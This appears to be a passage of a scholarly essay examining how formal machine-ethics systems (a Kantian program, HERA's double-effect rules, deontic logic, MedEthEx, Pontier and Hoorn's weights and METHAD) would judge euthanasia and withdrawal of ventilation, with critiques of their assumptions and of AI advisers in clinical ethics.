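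In the example that bears on mercy killing, Bob is in so much pain that he wants to kill himself. The model has one action, "suicide", and one consequence, "dead", which is also the goal. The suicide affects Bob and causes the goal, so it treats him as a means. It doesn't treat him as an end, because he no longer exists once he is dead, so the goal can't benefit him. The program therefore forbids the suicide on both readings.

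This result does not depend on harm to Bob. Lindner and Bentzen change the action to "amputate" and the consequence to "survives", and record that the amputation harms Bob while survival benefits him. The program permits the operation because its goal benefits Bob. That seems right, but it makes the treatment of suicide look odd. Bob wants to die because of his pain, which the model omits. Kant objected that the suicidal man uses himself to get relief, whereas the program rejects Bob's suicide because his only recorded goal benefits nobody.

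### The ventilator case under Kant's rule

Lindner and Bentzen do not discuss euthanasia. The verdicts below on the ventilator case come from applying their published definitions by hand.

Suppose a doctor wants to give the woman a lethal injection in order to end her suffering. The programmer writes two equations, with ":=" meaning "is true if":

Dead := injection

Pain ends := dead

The doctor's goal is "pain ends", which the model records as good for the woman. The injection affects her and causes the goal, so it treats her as a means. But the goal benefits her and no goal harms her, so the injection also treats her as an end, and the program permits it. Recording her death as bad for her doesn't change the result, because her death then has the same role as the lost leg in the amputation. The program would permit Bob's suicide for the same reason if his model included the relief he hoped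 for.

A Kantian could object to recording "pain ends" as a benefit. If Bob can't benefit from being dead because he no longer exists, it is hard to see how he could benefit from an absence of pain that begins at the same moment. The usual answer is that the woman's life as a whole goes better without its last 20 days, which is what people mean by "better off dead". In the program, this old dispute is about whether "pain ends" should get a plus sign. The model can't express Velleman's argument, because it records only what is good or bad *for* each person, and he thinks that morality also has to respect a value *in* the person that is not a benefit to anyone.

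The injection remains permissible even if the woman wants to live. Neither her request nor her objection appears in the model, because the definitions have no place for consent. Adding a consequence called "wish overridden" and marking it as bad for her would not change the result, because the test for treating someone as an end covers only the action's goals, and overriding her wish is not the doctor's goal. This departs seriously from Kant, who explained the wrong of a false promise partly by saying that the victim could not possibly agree to it. The program also forbids a false promise, but only because the promiser's goal is bad for the victim.

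The obvious fix is to require the consent of anyone an action uses as a means. The program would then permit the injection for the woman who asks to die and forbid it for the woman who wants to live. For the woman who can't state a wish, the programmer would still have to decide whether missing consent counts as refusal.

Even without consent, the Kantian program can distinguish a compassionate killer from a greedy one, which a utilitarian program can't do. If an heir gives the same injection only to inherit, the woman's death is a means to a goal that does nothing for her, so the program forbids it. It also forbids a hospital to kill her just to free the ventilator. The protection is weak, however, because the heir can get around it as Bob did with the flowers, by listing her relief as a second goal. The definitions don't take into account which goal actually motivated him.

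On Reading 2, another person's grief can be enough for the program to forbid the injection. Suppose the woman's brother will grieve for her, and the model records his grief as a separate consequence of her death that affects him badly. On Reading 1, he is not a means, since his grief doesn't help to end her pain. On Reading 2, he is a means simply because the injection affects him, and as no goal benefits him, the program forbids it, even if his sister has begged for it. The program would also forbid deep sedation if the drugs hastened her death. A programmer can accidentally produce the same result on Reading 1, for the same family, by recording that her *death* affects the brother instead of giving his grief its own variable. Her death does help to end her pain, so he is now affected by a means to the goal.

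Lindner and Bentzen add a principle based on Kant's duty to help others. Among the permitted actions, the agent should choose the one whose goals benefit the most people, and if several tie, it may choose among them freely or at random. On Reading 1, sedation and injection are both meant to relieve the woman, and continued treatment is meant to keep her alive. Each action therefore has one beneficiary, so all three tie, and the program could pick the lethal injection at random for a woman who wants to live.

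### Double effect as a formula

The Kantian test permits a harmful means if the goal benefits the person harmed. Double effect is stricter about means, so it is the more natural rule for anyone who wants to forbid the injection but allow sedation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the rule to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

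Bentzen gave the principle a formal semantics in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), so that a computer can decide whether an action is permissible by checking whether a formula is true. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, include a version in HERA. The programmer gives each action and consequence a whole number for its value and lists what the agent intends. An action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

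1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence causes a good one.
5. The consequences of the act are good on balance.

Suppose the woman's death has a value of −2 and the end of her distress +3. (These numbers and the application to her case are illustrative, not from the HERA papers.) If the injection is neutral in itself and the doctor intends only her relief, it meets the first three conditions. It also meets the fifth, because the total is +1. It fails the fourth because her death is what ends her distress, and it would still fail if the value of relief were +300.

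Now suppose the doctor uses deep sedation, which hastens her death. The values are the same, so the total is again +1. But if the program sets "dead" to false, the woman is still unconscious and her distress still ends. Her death doesn't cause her relief, so sedation meets all five conditions. A utilitarian program that used only these totals would rate the two acts equally.

Sedation passes only if unconsciousness is not a harm. If the programmer gives unconsciousness a value of −1, a bad consequence causes the relief, and sedation fails the same condition as the injection. For the woman who wants to live, losing her remaining conscious time could well be a harm. Taken literally, the condition also forbids amputating a leg to save a life. Lindner and Bentzen point out that the principle "strictly speaking never allows negative means to an end". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says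 that plausible versions allow this kind of harm, but in those versions the condition can't be a simple ban on bad means.

The encyclopedia also corrects the usual medical example, in which a doctor relieves pain with morphine that she knows will shorten the patient's life. Palliative care specialists have repeatedly called the belief that morphine has this effect a myth, because carefully adjusted doses rarely depress breathing. A programmer who wrote "dead := morphine" would encode a false belief that can lead doctors to undertreat pain.

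#### If death is not a harm

The verdict on the injection depends on the number assigned to death. If the programmer changes it from −2 to 0, the injection no longer has a bad consequence that could cause a good one, and it meets all five conditions. The code is following the doctrine of double effect here, which restricts only harms. Anyone who uses the doctrine against euthanasia therefore first has to show that death is bad for a person who says it isn't.

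The change would also permit killing the woman who wants to live, because this model, like the Kantian one, leaves out her wish. A programmer could code death as bad unless she asks for it, which would give sensible verdicts in both cases. But her wish would then determine whether she may have the injection, and double effect would add little.

Traditional Catholic defenders of the principle can answer that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong in itself, whether or not death is bad for the patient. HERA can represent this view if the programmer gives the act of injecting a negative value, so that it fails the first condition whatever value death is given. Lindner and colleagues suggest the same method for people who think lying is wrong in itself. The method reliably gives the traditional verdict on killing, but only because the programmer has entered that verdict as an assumption.

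#### How the programmer describes the death

Whether an act passes the fourth condition also depends on how detailed the model is. Dutch doctors who perform euthanasia normally induce a coma first and then give a second drug that stops the patient's breathing. In a model with both steps, the coma ends the woman's distress before she dies. Her death no longer causes anything good, so the injection passes the fourth condition, as sedation does.

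Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to what an agent does that calling them side effects seems artificial. The natural reply is that the second drug has no purpose except to kill, so the doctor must intend the death and the injection fails the second condition. I think most people would find that convincing, but HERA can't make that inference, because it takes the doctor's intentions from a list that somebody has typed in.

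The same gap affects sedation without artificial food and water. In 1997, US Chief Justice William Rehnquist cited double effect in support of this practice, in a Supreme Court decision that rejected arguments for physician-assisted suicide. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock replied that the principle, applied consistently, would forbid it, since doctors withhold life-prolonging treatment to hasten death. HERA could permit or forbid the practice, depending on how the programmer enters it. Withholding food and water from a woman who is already unconscious does nothing to relieve her, so as a separate action it has no good consequence to intend and fails the third condition. But each option in a HERA model contains exactly one action. If the programmer enters "sedate and withhold food" as a single action, it has a good consequence and passes as long as nobody lists her death as intended.

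Withdrawing the ventilator is even harder to classify. If the doctor's goal is to end the woman's distress and only her death will end it, withdrawal fails for the same reason as the injection. If the goal is to respect her refusal of treatment, her death is a side effect, and withdrawal can pass. If the programmer describes withdrawal as refraining from ventilation, there is no verdict, because Lindner and colleagues model refraining as having no direct consequences and mark the principle "not applicable".

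Another problem is that a but-for test doesn't count an act as a cause of death if the victim would have died anyway. In one of HERA's test cases, an overloaded boat will sink unless the crew throw the biggest passenger into the sea. The program finds this permissible under double effect, although it looks like a clear case of killing one person to save others. In the model, the passenger would drown anyway if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death. The same problem can arise with the woman on the ventilator, who will die within 20 days whatever her doctors do. If the programmer writes "dead within a month" instead of "dead today", the injection no longer counts as a cause of her death. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge the general limitation, using the example of someone who shoots a man just after he has been fatally poisoned.

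#### A version with beliefs and intentions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, use a richer logic that can represent what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their conditions resemble HERA's, but the net benefit must exceed a threshold, and the agent must wish the situation were different and that it did not have to act. The last condition would distinguish a reluctant doctor from an enthusiastic one, but it requires reasoning about hypothetical situations, and they leave it for future work.

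They tested the other conditions on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Switching it to a track where it would kill one person met the conditions. Pushing someone in front of it did not, because that person's death would be the means of stopping it. After a simulation had worked out the consequences, the logical checks took about 1.1 seconds for the two cases together.

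The program tests whether a harm is a means by removing every statement that mentions the people or things involved in it, then checking whether the good effect still follows. This works for trolleys. If the man on the side track disappears, switching still saves the other two, but if the man on the bridge disappears, nothing stops the trolley. The test fails for the woman on the ventilator because her death and her relief happen to the same person, so removing every statement about her also removes her relief. If the model counts her as free of distress after her death, the test classes her death as a means to her relief, even under deep sedation, and forbids an act that double effect is supposed to allow. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit, using the example of a bat and a window, that their definition stops being intuitive when the two effects share an object. In medicine, the harm and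 the benefit usually both happen to the patient.

Their formula for net benefit also adds up the value of each effect at every moment until a chosen end point, so a programmer has to decide whether the woman's death still counts as bad after the day she would have died anyway. Neither program can represent a *risk* of hastening death. HERA's variables are either true or false, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their logic cannot handle uncertainty, so a programmer has to treat "some risk" as either "certain" or "none".

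In the table, sedation hastens the woman's death, unconsciousness is not a harm, and the good of relief outweighs the harm of death. The injection brings relief by killing her, without first putting her in a coma.

| Rule and what the programmer records | Injection, she asks to die | Injection, she wants to live | Deep sedation for relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantian test, goal of the injection is "dead" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
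| Kantian test, Reading 1, goal is "pain ends" | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Kantian test, Reading 2, same goal, grieving brother | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| HERA's double effect, death is a harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| HERA's double effect, death is not a harm | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The two injection columns are identical, although for most people the difference between them is the most important fact in the case. Lindner and colleagues partly address disagreement between the rows by giving HERA several principles, so that a robot could notice when these conflict, hesitate, and ask people what they think is right. But a robot that compared only the second and last rows would find complete agreement and have no reason to ask anyone before killing a woman who wants to live.

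### Killing gently

A rule against killing causes a different problem when someone is going to break it. A country that bans euthanasia might still require a doctor who kills a patient anyway to do it painlessly. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only when someone violates another obligation. In 1984, James Forrester showed that standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation and permission, can turn such a rule into a duty to kill.

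Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, sets out the argument step by step:

1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. Smith ought to see to it that, if he murders Jones, he does so gently.
3. So if Smith does murder Jones, he ought to do it gently.
4. Smith does in fact murder Jones.
5. So he ought to murder Jones gently.
6. Anyone who murders Jones gently murders Jones.
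7. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

Step 3 uses the principle that if a conditional is obligatory and its condition is true, then its consequent is obligatory. Step 7 uses the principle that whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. In symbols, if *p* implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*, where O means "it is obligatory that". Step 7 contradicts step 1 because standard deontic logic does not allow an act and its omission to both be obligatory.

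A hospital program could reach the same conclusion from the rules "do not give a lethal injection" and "if you give one, make it painless", together with the fact that a doctor is giving one. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) explains that two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory in this logic, so the program could then also prove that the doctor ought to make the injection as painful as possible.

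Forrester suspected that the principle behind step 7 was at fault. *Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019) reports that a search for a purely logical proof of the paradox fails, because logic alone doesn't establish that gentle murder is murder. That has to be added as an assumption, but any usable program would need it. Giving up the principle behind step 7 would block the paradox, but it would also block many harmless inferences. A program given the rule that a nurse ought to sedate a patient and monitor her breathing could no longer conclude that the nurse ought to sedate her.

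Another approach treats conditional obligation as basic. It replaces the ordinary "if" inside an obligation with a two-place operator, O(A/B), which means that A is obligatory if B is the case. "Gentleness is obligatory given murder" then doesn't automatically become a plain obligation to murder gently when a murder happens, so the argument fails at step 3. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord chose such an operator because it blocks the standard contradictions. The programmer still has to specify when a conditional obligation should guide action, or the rule about painlessness will never apply to anyone.

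Some philosophers think the mistake is about what is obligatory. On this view, Smith has a duty to be gentle in any killing he does, but no duty to kill. Forrester thought his adverb "gently" ruled out solutions of this type, but others disagree. Joaquin argues that obligations apply to imperatives, such as "do it gently", and not to descriptions of what someone does. On this account, step 6, that gentle murder is murder, can't support any conclusion about what Smith ought to do. Joaquin also notes that there is no consensus on the right solution.

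Programmers have tended to look for practical fixes, but these have side effects. In *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025), an obligation must be consistent with the known facts before the system can derive it. The ban on killing therefore seems to drop out once the killing is a recorded fact, which removes the contradiction but also the system's basis for saying that the killer did wrong. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) writes the rules as constraints on which situations are possible. Smith can refrain from killing or kill gently, but there is no possible situation in which he kills violently. This would suit a robot planning its own actions, but it is less suitable for a program that reviews hospital deaths, because a botched and painful injection is the sort of case it most needs to describe.

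Ruhr University Bochum's *The limitations of Standard Deontic Logic* describes the ordinary intuition that not killing is best, killing gently is worse, and killing violently is worst. A program can store that ranking by giving worse outcomes larger penalties. It can then rank a gentle killing above a violent one without implying that anyone should kill. This is probably the most useful repair for a hospital.

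It still matters where the ranking places a lethal injection that a competent patient has requested. An opponent of euthanasia will treat it as the least bad way of breaking the rule, while a defender will say that her request is an exception, so the doctor hasn't broken the rule. These are different instructions in code, because an exception cancels the duty, whereas a contrary-to-duty rule applies only after someone has violated it. Under both programs, the injection should be painless, but only the opponent's would record that the doctor had done something wrong.

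## Systems that balance medical duties

Hospital ethics committees usually weigh a short list of duties, any of which can outweigh the others in a particular case, and seldom settle a case by choosing between Kant's and Bentham's theories. A program can imitate this weighing by giving each duty a number, but someone still has to decide how to combine the numbers.

### The four principles

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published the standard list of medical duties in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Beneficence requires doctors to promote their patients' welfare, and non-maleficence requires them not to inflict harm. Respect for autonomy gives patients the right to make informed decisions about their own bodies. Justice requires a fair distribution of medical resources. All four are what the philosopher W.D. Ross called prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless another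 duty outweighs it in a particular case.

Beauchamp and Childress drew the principles from everyday moral convictions so that doctors who disagree about moral theory can still share them. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to use them, one that appeals to programmers: the same few factors come up in every type of case.

The four principles are not ranked, however. Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, point out that autonomy sometimes prevails but sometimes gives way when the patient's capacity is diminished or serious harm is very likely. For the woman on the ventilator who asks to die, autonomy favours granting her request and so, probably, does beneficence, since her distress would end. Non-maleficence opposes it if death is a harm to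 her. Justice matters only if somebody else needs the ventilator. With no ranking to follow, a programmer has to set the balance by hand or have the program learn it from cases.

### MedEthEx

Anderson, Anderson and Armen, who also wrote Jeremy, used machine learning in their program MedEthEx (2006). It deals with a single dilemma, in which a patient has refused a treatment that a health care worker recommends. The worker can either try again to change the patient's mind or accept the decision as final. The program uses three of the four duties, all but justice. It scores each option on each duty with a whole number from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (the fullest satisfaction), where 0 means the duty is not involved.

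The cases and their verdicts come from a book on surrogate decision-making by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In two of the cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure an infection that would otherwise probably kill him. One patient has an irrational fear of medicines, perhaps because a relative happened to die soon after taking one. The other has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid medication. Buchanan and Brock hold that the worker should try again with the frightened patient but accept the religious patient's refusal, because only the second patient's decision is fully autonomous.

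| Option | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again, either patient | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal from irrational fear | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Accept the refusal from religious belief | +2 | −2 | −2 |

A single point of autonomy separates the two patients, and it reverses the verdict.

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, which derives general logical rules from examples, to learn the relation "supersedes". This relation holds between two actions when the first is ethically preferable to the second. The program describes each pair of actions by the differences between their duty values. For the frightened patient, subtracting the values for accepting from those for trying again gives −2 for autonomy, +4 for non-maleficence and +4 for beneficence. Reversing the pair gives a negative example, a case where "supersedes" should not hold. The program starts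 with the most general hypothesis, that every action supersedes every other, and then raises the minimum differences it requires until no negative example meets them. If one set of minimums can't cover all the positive examples, the program adds another set as an alternative.

In words, the rule it arrived at is that a health care worker should challenge a patient's decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would violate non-maleficence at all or beneficence severely. If Δ stands for the value of trying again minus the value of accepting, the rule amounts to this:

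Try again supersedes accept if ΔAutonomy ≥ −2 and (ΔNon-maleficence ≥ 1 or ΔBeneficence ≥ 3)

The autonomy condition tests whether the decision is fully autonomous, because the difference is −3 if it is and −2 if it is not.

This dilemma allows 18 combinations of values, from two levels of autonomy and three levels each of harm and lost benefit. Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them and reported that the rule gave the right answer for the other 14. That is a good result from so few examples, but somebody had already turned each case into numbers before the test began. Most of the moral judgment lies in decisions such as scoring a religious refusal +2 and a fearful one +1, which the program does not make.

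### Pontier and Hoorn's weights

Anderson and colleagues learned a rule because they thought that simple weights could not express how the duties relate. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, tried weights anyway. Their reasoner scores each duty from −1 to +1, half of MedEthEx's values, and adds them up:

Morality = 1 × autonomy + 0.74 × non-maleficence + 0.52 × beneficence

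For the frightened patient, trying again scores 0.76 and accepting scores −0.76, which matches the ethicists' judgment. For the religious patient, accepting scores −0.26, so the formula gets the case wrong. Pontier and Hoorn therefore added a rule that gives an action 2 extra points if it fully satisfies autonomy. With this rule, the reasoner's answers matched Buchanan and Brock's in all six cases tested.

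No other choice of positive weights would have helped. In another of the six cases, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The ethicists say the doctor should try again. On MedEthEx's scale, trying again scores −1, +1 and +1, and accepting scores +1, −1 and −1. If the weights are A, N and B, trying again wins only if N + B is greater than A, while accepting the religious refusal wins only if N + B is less than three quarters of A. No positive weights can meet both conditions, so the Andersons were right. In these verdicts full autonomy works as a threshold, and the doctor should accept the decision of a patient who reaches it, however much harm follows.

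### The ventilator case on MedEthEx's scale

MedEthEx was not designed for requests to die, but its dilemma fits version 1 of the ventilator case quite well. The woman has asked for a lethal injection, and her doctors can accept her decision or try to change her mind. (The scores here are an illustration, and they ignore whether the law would let the doctors act.)

Pontier and Hoorn briefly consider such a request and say that a fully autonomous wish for euthanasia would get the same values as the religious refusal, because in both cases an autonomous decision leads to the patient's death. Accepting her decision would score +2 for autonomy and −2 for each of the other duties, and MedEthEx's rule would call for accepting it.

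Pontier and Hoorn immediately see a difficulty with pain, which they define as an internal constraint that makes a decision less than fully autonomous. The woman's suffering therefore counts against her request as well as for it. Her autonomy score drops to +1, accepting her decision still counts as a serious harm, and under the rule the doctors should now try to change her mind. Pontier and Hoorn then ask whether allowing euthanasia in a case of hopeless suffering is harmful at all. If death is a relief, accepting her decision scores +2 for both non-maleficence and beneficence, while keeping her alive scores −2 for both. The doctors then have no ground under the rule for challenging her, even if suffocation has clouded her judgement.

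The same scoring works for the woman who wants to live, if "try again" means trying to persuade her to choose death.

| How her death is scored | Asks to die, fully autonomous | Asks to die, less than fully autonomous | Wants to live, fully autonomous | Wants to live, less than fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the gravest harm | Accept | Try to change her mind | Accept | Accept |
| As relief | Accept | Accept | Accept | Try to change her mind |

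If the woman is fully autonomous, the program accepts her decision in every column, which neither the utilitarian programs nor the HERA models could guarantee. If her autonomy is in any doubt, the verdict depends on the score someone assigned to her death. In the last cell, the program recommends that doctors try to persuade a frightened, suffocating woman to choose death. Its only options are to try to persuade her or to accept her decision, so it can't recommend killing her, but few people would trust a program that gave this advice.

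A programmer might reasonably score her death as both a violation of non-maleficence (−2), because it ends her life, and a fulfillment of beneficence (+2), because it ends her distress. Under the formula, the doctors should then challenge her request if it is less than fully autonomous, because one violated duty is enough and the relief cannot offset it. Very little evidence supports this verdict. Non-maleficence and beneficence never conflict in the Buchanan and Brock cases, so those cases contain no evidence about how ethicists would weigh one against the other, which is the main question in mercy killing.

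The scale also fails to separate killing from letting die. If she asks her doctors to withdraw the ventilator instead of giving an injection, her wish, her death and all three numbers are the same. Someone who thinks killing is worse could score withdrawal as a milder harm, at −1, but the verdicts would not change, because any violation of non-maleficence is enough to satisfy the rule. Even a score of 0 wouldn't help if losing her life still counted as a severe loss of benefit. The programmer would have to add a separate duty not to kill, and the program would then need examples showing when other duties override it.

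In version 2 there is no decision to accept or challenge, so MedEthEx has nothing to say about her.

### METHAD

Meier and colleagues wanted a system that could handle more than one type of dilemma, including those involving patients who can't speak for themselves. Their Medical Ethics Advisor, METHAD, advises on whether to carry out or continue a medical intervention. For the woman on the ventilator, the question would be whether to continue ventilation.

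METHAD is a fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of concepts joined by weighted causal connections. It has 21 nodes and 54 connections. Some nodes stand for facts about the patient and others for principles. A connection can be positive, as between a patient's capacity to consent and the autonomy node, or negative, as between a fall in her quality of life and the node for non-maleficence. At each step, every node that receives connections updates its value:

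New value = f(sum of weight × value, over all the nodes that influence it)

Here f is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the step until the values settle, then reads its recommendation from an output node, where 0 means strongly against the intervention and 1 means strongly in favour. For example, when a competent patient refuses a life-saving treatment, the output first rises sharply because the medical benefit is large, then falls as the effect of the refusal spreads through the map.

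The user supplies 20 inputs. For beneficence, these include how much the intervention would improve the patient's life expectancy and quality of life, and how likely each improvement is. For non-maleficence, they include the size and likelihood of possible losses in both. The patient can use a slider to show whether she prefers a longer life or a better one, and can state how much risk she is willing to take. The user rates her decisional capacity at one of four levels instead of the usual yes or no. If her capacity is impaired, the user also rates how well any advance directive fits the present decision and how well a surrogate knows her wishes.

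These inputs cover much of what version 2 of the ventilator case needs. A directive that clearly mentions ventilators should count heavily, a vague one less, and the account of a brother who has not seen her for years less still. If nobody knows anything about her wishes, METHAD is supposed to rely on beneficence and non-maleficence alone. It would then recommend for or against continued ventilation based on someone else's estimate of the length and quality of her remaining life.

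A lethal injection fits the form badly. The user could enter it as an intervention that is certain to shorten the woman's life by 20 days. But the form also covers her quality of life afterwards, which the user can't rate because she will be dead.

Meier and colleagues left out justice because they found no agreement on what it requires. Libertarian, egalitarian, communitarian and utilitarian theories divide medical resources differently, and so do national health systems. METHAD therefore considers only the individual patient, and users have to settle questions of cost and scarcity themselves. Reassuringly, the program cannot recommend disconnecting the woman on the ventilator to give the machine to another patient.

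#### Training and accuracy

A genetic algorithm sets the weights of the connections. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those whose results come closest to the known answers, combines them into new sets, and occasionally changes a weight at random. It stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

The known answers came from 69 cases in published collections, plus variations that each changed a single value. The designers rejected court judgments because courts weigh factors that have no bearing on medical ethics, and public surveys because they thought surveys could not reflect the detail of real cases. They decided to imitate clinical ethics committees, but their own ethics team specified what a committee would most likely decide when a collection did not suggest a solution.

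METHAD was trained on two thirds of the cases and tested on the remaining third, using three different splits and ten models for each split. An output of 0.5 or more counted as approval.

| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement on training cases | Agreement on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
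| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All cases, including two types not shown | 69 | 92% | 75% |

The 14 cases of withholding or withdrawing treatment are the closest to the ventilator case, and METHAD did better on them than it did on average. But each test included only about five of them, so one difficult case could change the result a lot. None of the seven types is euthanasia by injection. METHAD did very poorly on mental health, but three cases are too few to show much about how it would handle a patient like the depressed woman whom Chabot helped to die.

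METHAD at first made errors about competent patients who refuse very beneficial treatment, such as Jehovah's Witnesses who reject blood transfusions. It rated treating them against their will 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the ethicists did. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, explains that in most training cases the patient wanted whatever was medically best, so the program had too few examples to learn from in which a refusal overrides the benefit. He adds that an early version of ChatGPT went wrong on the same kind of case. The designers fixed the problem by adding variations in which autonomy decides the outcome. This made the program more accurate, but they used their own moral knowledge to recognise the error and adjusted the examples until it went away. With less familiar dilemmas, they might not know which answers to correct.

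Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, object that METHAD's output has no neutral midpoint, so it leans towards intervention. They also think it leaves out fairness and gives too much weight to consequences, because it in effect counts outcomes twice, as benefits and as harms. The objection about the midpoint is correct but minor, since it affects only an output of exactly 0.5. The objection about consequences is less convincing, because training sets the weights, so two outcome nodes need not count double. Their more serious objection is that many of the inputs are subjective. Two nurses could rate the same woman's quality of life differently and get opposite recommendations.

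Their own model scores the agent, the deed and the consequences from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. They would at first let machines decide only when all three agree. Mercy killing would rarely qualify, because the agent's motive is compassionate but the deed is a killing.

### Learning from fallible committees

METHAD's accuracy is how often it agrees with ethicists, who may be wrong. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare it with software that detects lung cancer. Such software can outperform radiologists because it is trained partly on early scans in which radiologists missed a tumour that later tests confirmed. No later test reveals that an ethics committee was wrong to let a patient die. A program trained only on committees' verdicts can at best reproduce them, including their errors.

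They consider the reply that METHAD could learn from many committees at once and so avoid the failings of any one of them. Such a system would probably help with random errors and individual prejudices, and it would also be useful at night or in an emergency, when no committee can meet. But pooling can't remove an error that most committees share, and committees would disagree about euthanasia for reasons other than error. Averaging verdicts from places that permit lethal injections with verdicts from places that punish them as murder might produce a recommendation that nobody accepts.

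Their other criticism is that METHAD learned from fairly obvious cases. For instance, doctors should clearly perform painful emergency surgery on an unconscious adult if it will very likely save his life. They contrast this with the case of Charlie Gard, a British baby with a severe genetic disease whose parents and doctors fought in court over his treatment. The question was whether a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life was worth three months of painful intensive care. A trade-off between suffering and survival that is right in an easy case may not be right in a hard one, whereas a tumour looks much the same from one patient to the next. The case of the woman on the ventilator is hard if she asks for an injection, and easier if she competently refuses further ventilation.

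Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that hard cases may have no single right answer, but that a program could still show which weightings lead to ending treatment and which to continuing it, so that people at least know what they disagree about. They also suggest training a program on very large numbers of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases, which might teach it more about intentions, harms and relationships than 69 textbook examples can. That alone would not resolve mercy killing, since ordinary people are divided about it too.

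Byrnes and Robinson doubt that seeing the weights helps much. They describe a 17-year-old who had taken HIV medication all his life and began refusing it in hospital. An ethicist explained to the nurses that forcing a single life-saving dose on a patient can be right, but that this boy would need forced doses twice a day indefinitely, and the treatment could not succeed without his cooperation. A program could have reported only that autonomy outweighed beneficence, which Byrnes and Robinson compare to explaining that a football team won because it scored more points.

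They also see a dilemma about authority. If staff may ignore the program whenever they disagree, consulting it achieves nothing, but if they must obey it, nobody can stop a bad recommendation. The second danger is one reason to keep such a program advisory. Meier goes further and thinks humans should make real decisions for now, since clinical use would require much better agreement than 75%. The first objection seems too strong, because an adviser can be useful without being obeyed. Suppose METHAD returns 0.3 for continuing the woman's ventilation and her doctors want to continue. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest that if the doctors compared their own weights with the program's, they would have to explain why prolonging life should count for more in her case. They may have a good reason, and she or her family could then hear it and dispute it.

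## When a machine may override what a person wants

MedEthEx could advise a doctor to challenge a patient's refusal, but it had no option to act against her decision. A system that controlled a ventilator or a syringe would have that option. Philosophers call it paternalism to act against a person's will for her own good. Near the end of life, a paternalistic machine could kill a woman who wants to live, on the grounds that she would be better off dead, or keep a woman alive who wants to die. The two cases are symmetrical in a utilitarian calculation, since each sets a wish against an estimate of welfare, but many deontologists treat them very differently.

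### Killing someone who wants to live

The best-known utilitarian argument for leaving people alone comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that preventing harm to others is the only good reason for coercing an adult. Other people may advise her or plead with her, but they may not force her for her own good. He based this on the view, which Singer borrows, that people are the best judges of their own interests, rather than on an abstract right. He argued that when society interferes in someone's private affairs, it will probably misjudge them.

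This argument is strong when the interference is killing. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred patients who want to live would be better off dead, and that a machine classifies patients correctly 95% of the time. Among 10,000 patients who want to live, it would pick out 95 of the 100 who would be better off dead, but also 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six of the killings it recommended would be mistakes.

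But the argument depends on the error rate. A machine that was right 99.9% of the time would recommend about 100 correct killings and 10 mistaken ones, and Mill's point about ignorance would be much weaker. Such a figure would be hard to confirm, because each killing would destroy the evidence that it was a mistake. Singer accepts in *Practical Ethics* that killing someone against her will could in principle be justified, for instance if sadists have captured her and will torture her to death, and she doesn't yet know it. He thinks such cases are more common in fiction than in life, and that it may be best to put them out of our minds. That is sensible advice for doctors, but it still makes the woman's protection depend on such cases being rare.

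Philippa Foot (1977), in *Euthanasia*, gives a reason that doesn't depend on anyone's error rate. She distinguishes two virtues, justice and charity. Justice covers what people owe each other as a matter of right, including non-interference and some services. Charity attaches us to the good of others. Killing someone usually offends against both, but it can offend against one without the other.

Foot's example is a retreating army that has to abandon its wounded in a desert or in snow, where they will starve or be captured by a cruel enemy. Soldiers have often shot their comrades out of mercy in such situations. Suppose one of the wounded demands to be left alive. Foot does not say that his wish to live makes his life good, and she cites the memoirs of Dmitri Panin, a prisoner in Stalin's camps, who saw people cling to life more firmly as their conditions became more desperate. She grants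 that the soldier may be better off dead and that charity would favour shooting him, but she denies that his comrades have any right to do it, because where rights exist "it is a man's will that counts". Likewise, we may not destroy a man's possessions against his will just because he would be better off without them.

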